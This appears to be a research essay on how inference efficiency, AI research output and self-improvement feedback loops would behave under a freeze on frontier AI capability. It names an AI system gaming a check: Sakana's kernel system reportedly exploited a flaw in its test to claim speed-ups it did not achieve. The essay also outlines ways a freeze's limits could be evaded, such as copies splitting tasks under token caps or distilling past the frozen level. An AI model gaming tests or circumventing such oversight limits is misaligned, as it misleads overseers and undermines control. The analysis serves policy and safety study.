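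During a freeze, developers couldn't offer a smarter model, so they would have to compete on cost. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that a shortage of chips may lead AI companies to work harder on serving models efficiently, and a fixed stock of chips would amount to a permanent shortage. The rate of 1.7 for the lowest scores is therefore probably too pessimistic for a frozen frontier. But a rate of 3 might not last, because the limits on batching, numerical precision and model size would remain.

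### Stopping the frontier

All the measured rates come from years when the best models kept improving, so there is no record of how fast efficiency improves when the best models stay at the same level.

The clearest loss from a freeze would be stronger teacher models. DeepSeek used R1 to train small models that were good for lower levels of capability, but none of them matched R1. A developer who wanted a cheap model at the frozen level would have no teacher above that level, so the student would have to match its teacher.

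The developer could partly get around this by letting the frozen model work much longer than usual on each problem, keeping only the solutions that pass a check, and training the student on those. The student would then learn from better work than the teacher normally produces. This method is easiest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The method could also produce a student that exceeds the frozen level, so whoever enforced the freeze would have to test each new small model before anyone used it.

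| Source of savings | During a freeze |
|---|---|
| Fuller batches, caching, speculative decoding | Continues up to the limits of the hardware |
| Fewer bits per number | Continues, but most of the gain is available only once |
| Sparse models and sparse attention | Continues if developers may still train models |
| Distillation | Continues if developers may still train models, but without stronger teachers |
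| Methods discovered while building better models | Slows or stops |
| Thinner markups | May continue, but doesn't help an owner of chips |

The savings that mattered most in the past may also be the most at risk. Among high-scoring models, the cost of running each parameter had fallen relatively little, so most of the decline at those scores must have come from needing fewer parameters, which developers achieve by training new models. Savings from serving software are safer, but a provider that had already filled its batches and reduced its precision would depend on new models for further savings much sooner.

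Whether a freeze allows new models depends on how the rules treat training. A ban on all training would end distillation, but a limit on the size of training runs might hardly affect it. The Qwen team's on-policy distillation took only 1,800 hours of chip time, which an eight-chip server could supply in about nine days. That figure excludes training the base model, but many base models already exist. A size limit would preserve more of the past rate of progress than a ban, but it would also give the authorities more models to check.

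A freeze would also let engineers who now work on making models more capable switch to making them cheaper to run, which might offset some of the loss. It is hard to say how much, because an efficiency team that has run out of easy improvements doesn't necessarily benefit from more members.

### From benchmarks to research

The estimate of 3 comes from exam-style questions, and a cheaper model with the same score on them might be worse at research. What matters to the owner is

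gain in research = gain on the benchmark × (new success rate ÷ old success rate)

with both success rates measured on research tasks. The gap that CAISI found between Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to success rates of 60% and 33%, suggests how large the correction could be. If a replacement model cost a third as much per attempt but had a gap like that on research tasks, the owner would get 1.65 times as many successes from the same chips, not 3 times as many.

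Small losses would also add up. If the owner replaced the model every year and each new model's success rate on research was a tenth lower than the last one's, 27-fold growth over three years would shrink to about 20-fold. The success rate would drop from, say, 60% to 44%, without the benchmark showing any loss of capability.

Better batching and exact speculative decoding avoid this problem because they keep the same model. So an owner who wants research done should value a threefold gain from serving software over a threefold gain from a new, smaller model, unless someone has tested the new model on actual research.

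Research may also use computing power differently than benchmarks do. Denain and colleagues caution that the number of tokens a model needs, relative to a person, varies greatly with the task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take, but on software tasks it uses more tokens than a person thinking for the same time.

Copies of a model need more memory when they work on long projects. In Dean's calculation, one of the specialised chips he expects for 2027 holds 5 TB of model weights and 11 TB of cache, which is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. If each copy needed 200,000 tokens to keep track of its project, the chip would have room for only 44. Shrinking the model would help less than usual, because even if the weights took up no space, the room for caches would grow only from 11 to 16 TB. The chip could then hold only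 1.45 times as many copies, unless the new model also stored less for each token.

The benchmarks could also understate the gain for research. GPQA Diamond's questions are short, so it doesn't capture most of the savings from prompt caching, which are very large for an agent working through a long project in many steps. I still expect the losses to outweigh this, because developers have much stronger reasons to optimise for well-known tests than for unusual research.

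### What extra copies add

Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done. A common way to express this is

research output = constant × Nᵏ

where N is the number of copies and k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, output rises as the square root of the number of copies, so 27 times as many copies produce 5.2 times as much research. With k at 0.75 they produce about 12 times as much, and with k at 0.25 only 2.3 times.

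The difference is just as large for the total research done during a pause. With k at 0.5 and the number of copies tripling each year, three years of work would add up to 7.6 times what the original 1,000 copies do in a year. Without any growth, the total would be 3 times that yearly output, so three years of efficiency gains multiply total research by only about 2.5.

The square root is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect k to be below 1. Copies of one model have the same training and may tend to have the same ideas. Some steps also can't start until others finish. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by our ability to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Better ways of organising the copies could raise k, and the copies themselves might help to find them.

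AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computation for research experiments and 6% for running the AI researchers. Each of the 300,000 copies he expects in early 2027 would then have the equivalent of nearly eight H100s for experiments. If the number of copies rose 27-fold and the chips for experiments stayed the same, each copy would have less than a third of an H100.

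How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose output is

output = constant × Aᵏ × E¹⁻ᵏ

where A is the work of the copies and E is the computation for experiments. If k is 0.5 and E stays fixed, making the copies 27 times more efficient again raises output 5.2-fold. Moving chips between the two uses doesn't improve on this. Under this formula, the best share of chips for the copies is always k, however efficient they become.

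If thinking can't replace experiments at all, the outlook is much worse. Suppose each unit of research needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of experiments, which initially use chips in Dean's ratio of 6 to 35. As the copies became more efficient, the owner would move chips from thinking to experiments. But experiments already use 35 of every 41 chips, so even a 27-fold gain in the copies' efficiency would raise output by only 16%.

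This extreme case is unlikely to hold exactly. A researcher with more time to think can design better experiments and skip pointless ones, and some alignment research is largely theoretical. Experiments that only run the frozen model would get cheaper along with the copies, although experiments that train new models might not. Dean's split is for a company racing to build better AI, and a programme focused on safety might choose a different one. Anyone planning such a programme would still need to know how much computation its experiments require before relying on the number of copies.

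Checking can also become a bottleneck. If people have to review every important result and the reviewers are busy half the time at the start, they can handle at most twice as many results, whether there are 3 times as many copies or 27. The copies could review each other's work, but that uses some of the extra labour, and it is a weak safeguard if the research is meant to find out whether the copies can be trusted.

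### More copies or more computation per task

An owner can use the savings to make each copy faster instead of running more copies. Dean calculates that 1,000 of his 2027 chips could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast setting makes each copy 30 times faster but reduces total token output by 93%.

The fast setting could still produce more research. If output is proportional to speed but only to the square root of the number of copies, the 1,000 fast copies would do about 1.4 times as much research as the 440,000 slow ones. If the exponent k were above about 0.56 instead of 0.5, the slow copies would do more. Dean expects companies to move somewhat towards speed in 2028, partly because each additional copy adds less than the last. But running a copy faster doesn't help while it is waiting for an experiment.

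The owner can also use more computation on each task, by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. This changes what the system can do, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and software can recognise a correct solution. If attempts become 27 times cheaper, the owner can make 27 for the price of one, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%.

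Falling costs also make longer tasks possible. If eight times the computation doubles the length of task a model can do, as Greenblatt suggested for fields where answers are easy to check, 27 times the computation triples it. A system limited to ten-hour tasks at the start of a freeze could do thirty-hour tasks three years later at the same cost. Extra computation adds little on shorter tasks, which the model can already do.

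An owner with a 27-fold gain must choose how to split it between more copies and more computation per task. The owner could run 27 times as many copies at the original computation per task, the same number of copies at 27 times the computation, or 9 times as many copies at 3 times the computation. By Greenblatt's rule, the last option would increase task length by a factor of 1.44. If k is low, more computation per task may well be the better use of the chips, and an owner who only wanted results would probably choose a mixture.

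The terms of a freeze must therefore specify how developers may use the savings. If they only forbid changes to the model's parameters, the system can still become more capable as inference gets cheaper. A limit on dollars or chip time per task has the same weakness, because each dollar or hour of chip time yields more reasoning every year. A limit on tokens per task would keep an unchanged model's capability steadier, but it would need revision whenever a new model replaced the old one, since the new model might do more with the same number of tokens.

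Even a token limit would be hard to enforce against a group of copies. If each copy may use a million tokens, 27 copies can try the same problem separately and submit the best answer, which amounts to giving one system 27 attempts. They can also divide a long task into pieces that each stay under the limit. A rule that prevented this would also prevent much of the cooperation that makes a large population of researchers useful. A looser rule would freeze each copy's capability but let the group solve problems that it couldn't solve at the start.

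## When the labour works on its own efficiency

The growth rates so far come from an industry where human engineers do much of the work of making inference cheaper. During a freeze, the chips' owner could assign some of the AI copies to that work. Any savings they found would let the same chips run more copies, which could look for further savings. This loop speeds up if the workforce grows faster than new savings get harder to find, and otherwise it slows down.

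### A model of the loop

Let E be efficiency, with E = 1 at the start of the freeze. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies is proportional to E. The model needs two more assumptions:

1. A larger workforce finds savings faster, in proportion to E^L. The exponent L plays the same role as k did for research output in general.
2. Each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, in proportion to E^B. The exponent B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

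If g is the growth rate at the start, efficiency grows at the proportional rate

(1/E) dE/dt = g E^L / E^B

and multiplying both sides by E gives

dE/dt = g E^(1 + L − B)

When L equals B, the two effects cancel and efficiency keeps growing at the rate g. Growth slows down if L is smaller than B and accelerates if L is larger. For unequal L and B, the solution is

E(t) = [1 − (L − B)gt]^(−1/(L − B))

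An initial rate of 3-fold a year means g = ln 3, or about 1.1. The table shows how many times more efficient the systems become.

| L − B | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 24 | about 1,000 |

In the top row, growth has slowed to about 1.5-fold a year by the end of the third year. In the bottom row, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 3.6 years, which is impossible, so a physical or algorithmic limit must take over first. For instance, each weight needs a minimum number of bits, and storing a model's knowledge takes a minimum number of parameters.

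After one year, all three cases are well inside the MIT estimate's 90% interval on GPQA Diamond, which runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so an observer could easily miss the start of an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of progress, and also finds that a system can start amplifying its own gains before anyone sees it speed up. Progress can also be rapid without any amplification, so a fast fall in prices is no evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

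The starting rate, g, also matters. Setting g to 1.1 assumes that the copies initially find savings as fast as the whole industry does now. A very large AI workforce might start faster, but a programme meant to produce alignment research would put only some of its copies on efficiency. If L is 0.5 and a tenth of the copies do this work, g falls to about a third of its value for the full workforce, which lowers the initial efficiency gain from 3-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

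Eth and Davidson (2025) give an invented example of the same loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. In the example, AI researchers become cheaper to run but no smarter. At first the hardware runs one researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If it takes only 1.5 times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

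### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson use a single number, r, for the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In the model above, r corresponds to L/B, so the loop accelerates if r is greater than 1. They report these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
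| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Most of the five estimates are above 1, but none is about the cost of running a language model. Eth and Davidson consider the one for image recognition the most relevant, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate concerns the computation needed for training and uses the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that progress in software is usually not measured frequently.

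Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They raise r by up to a factor of 2 because some improvements, such as better training and faster token generation, multiply each other. They allow perhaps another factor of 2 for gains in capability, which the efficiency data mostly don't measure. This gives a rough range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers couldn't keep getting more chips for experiments.

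A freeze on capability would also remove the gains that Eth and Davidson added for capability. If those gains account for a full factor of 2, their range falls to between 0.25 and 1, and the loop would at best keep growing steadily. This correction is rough, since they didn't calculate the range by strict multiplication, but it is large enough to change the answer.

Growth that is slowing can still be fast for a while. In another of their examples, r is 0.7 and fully automating AI research shortens the first doubling to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The 30-fold improvement includes gains in capability. Savings in inference alone would have to come from the remaining room to improve batching, precision and model size, and a workforce that large might use up the easy savings within months.

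The adjustments are the weakest part of these estimates. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought's follow-up, objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find some support for returns high enough to accelerate progress, but think the data are weak and the models probably misspecified. They recommend experiments to measure the returns directly.

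### Why cheaper copies make a weaker loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied the wider loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress in capability can accelerate without growing outside inputs, such as more people or more chips, if

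return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which again corresponds to L/B. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, so a 10% gain in training efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.6 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

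Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, when the index had risen about 16 points since early 2025. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham's team think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

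That conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. They used a factor of 3 a year but also list a newer Epoch AI estimate of 10. With a factor of 10 and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. On the other hand, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

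Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms don't improve faster in response, the measured return to research will fall. Two of the paper's writers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

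With capability frozen, better algorithms no longer make the researchers smarter. They only make room for more copies. A 10% gain in efficiency allows 10% more copies, and research effort rises by 10% only if it consists entirely of the copies' work. The condition for acceleration becomes

return to research × share of research effort that comes from the copies > 1

where the share is the percentage rise in effort from 1% more copies. It can't exceed 1 when effort has constant returns to scale, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If the return to research is also 1, the loop can at best produce steady growth. If the copies contribute half of the effort and the rest is human work and experiments that don't get any cheaper, the product is 0.5 and growth slows down.

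The ratio of L to B determines whether growth slows, and their difference determines how quickly. With L = 0.5 and B = 1, the difference is −0.5 and efficiency rises 7-fold in three years, as in the table. With L = 0.25 and B = 0.5, the ratio is the same but the difference is −0.25, and efficiency rises about 11-fold. Both are well short of 27-fold. The published estimates of returns are mostly of the ratio, so they can't distinguish between these two paths.

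A loop that also raises capability could be two or three times as strong. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one more ECI point adds as much AI labour as 16% to 35% more copies. A 10% gain in training efficiency would then be worth about 10% to 20% more copies. If the same research also made the systems 10% cheaper to run, the owner could afford about 10% more copies as well, for a combined gain of about 20% to 30%. If the copies contributed half of the effort, the product would rise from 0.5 to between 1 and 1.5. These figures combine two older studies of different tasks, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

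A freeze could turn a self-sustaining loop into one that slows down, but only if the freeze held. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can use cheaper training to build a larger, more capable model. Copies that found better ways to train small, cheap models would probably also find methods that help with large ones.

### Whether experiments hold it back

The share of effort that comes from the copies may also shrink as their number grows. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the case for this uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

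research rate = (½N^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where N is the number of copies and X is the computation for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and a negative ρ means that a shortage of either one eventually stops progress from speeding up.

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and X stays at 1. As N grows without limit, N^ρ approaches zero, and the research rate approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Davidson gives a cap of about 30. With 27 times as many copies, research goes only about 4 times faster. At that point, 1% more copies speeds research up by only a third of a percent, down from half a percent at the start. In the feedback model, L therefore falls as the population grows, so a loop that accelerates at first can slow down later.

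Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, as Epoch AI conceded when it made this argument. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how well labour can replace computation. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The formula with ρ = −0.2 also fits history badly. The ratio of computation to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither input seems to have become a hard limit. A defender of the formula could reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which may have changed much less.

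Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop unpromising runs early.

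In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson gives a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. His team found that the algorithmic improvements that most raised capability at large scale also took the most computation to find and validate. Eth and Davidson themselves worry that researchers with fixed hardware would run out of easy improvements sooner than past researchers, who got new hardware every few years and could keep picking the easiest improvements at each new scale.

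For inference, how much the experiment bottleneck matters probably depends on the kind of saving. An engineer can test a new way of scheduling requests in minutes on a few chips, and the test gets cheaper as serving improves. The bottleneck should therefore matter little for serving software, where the main constraint is how much is left to gain. A new design for a smaller model needs training runs and broad tests of capability, so a shortage of chips for experiments could slow that work considerably. Such a slowdown would weaken the loop, because most of the past savings at high scores came from smaller models.

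A frozen system would at least make it easier to measure the returns. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computation, then comparing their progress. They suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. An owner could run two groups of copies, one twice as large as the other, with the same number of chips for experiments, and see how much more the larger group saved.

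### AI systems that optimise AI code

There is direct evidence that AI systems can make AI software faster. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error:

1. Gemini models propose changes to an existing program.
2. An automatic evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
3. The best versions become starting points for the next round of proposals.

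AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program that performs a single operation on a chip, 23% faster. Google used the kernel to train Gemini, and total training time fell by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

Serving has the same structure. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for attention up to 32.5% faster. If attention took 30% of the time of a writing step, a gain of that size would shorten the step by about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues write the general case as

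1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two parts whose costs add up. If AI systems improve only the second part, its cost shrinks towards zero while the cost of the first stays the same. The result is what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the first part accounts for nearly all of the cost.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The recovered machines can run more copies of a model, so the gain applies directly to serving. But efficiency that triples each year grows by 0.7% in a little over two days, so a self-sustaining loop would need a steady supply of such discoveries.

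Reported gains are larger on kernel-writing benchmarks, though some of the results were false. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said it had built a system that wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common versions. Outside users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and Sakana acknowledged that some of the kernels did not do all the required work. That month, METR removed flawed tasks from KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems, and measured an average speed-up of about 1.8 times on the rest.

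METR's factor of 1.8 is much better evidence than Sakana's factor of 100, but it still overstates the likely gain for a large provider. METR's baseline was code from a standard software library, while large providers already employ specialists to tune their most important kernels. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% of its theoretical efficiency can improve by at most a factor of 2.

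The fastest improvement comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which the company asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and the figures measure how well the models optimise one piece of code, not how much cheaper the company's training or serving became. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code is very inefficient, and code that a provider pays to run on hundreds of thousands of chips is unlikely to be that wasteful.

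Models have become much better at optimisation when a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such problems, but often fail at complex debugging. The researchers expect AI to help more with inference, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, than with new model designs. They also note that automated optimisation often reaches diminishing returns quickly.

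The closest evidence on serving costs comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that its own models had helped to find software savings. The savings amount to a factor of about 1.44 at most, which equals about four months of progress at 3-fold a year. Human engineers also contributed, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much it would have saved without the models. To demonstrate a feedback loop, OpenAI would also have to show that the chips it freed led to further savings.
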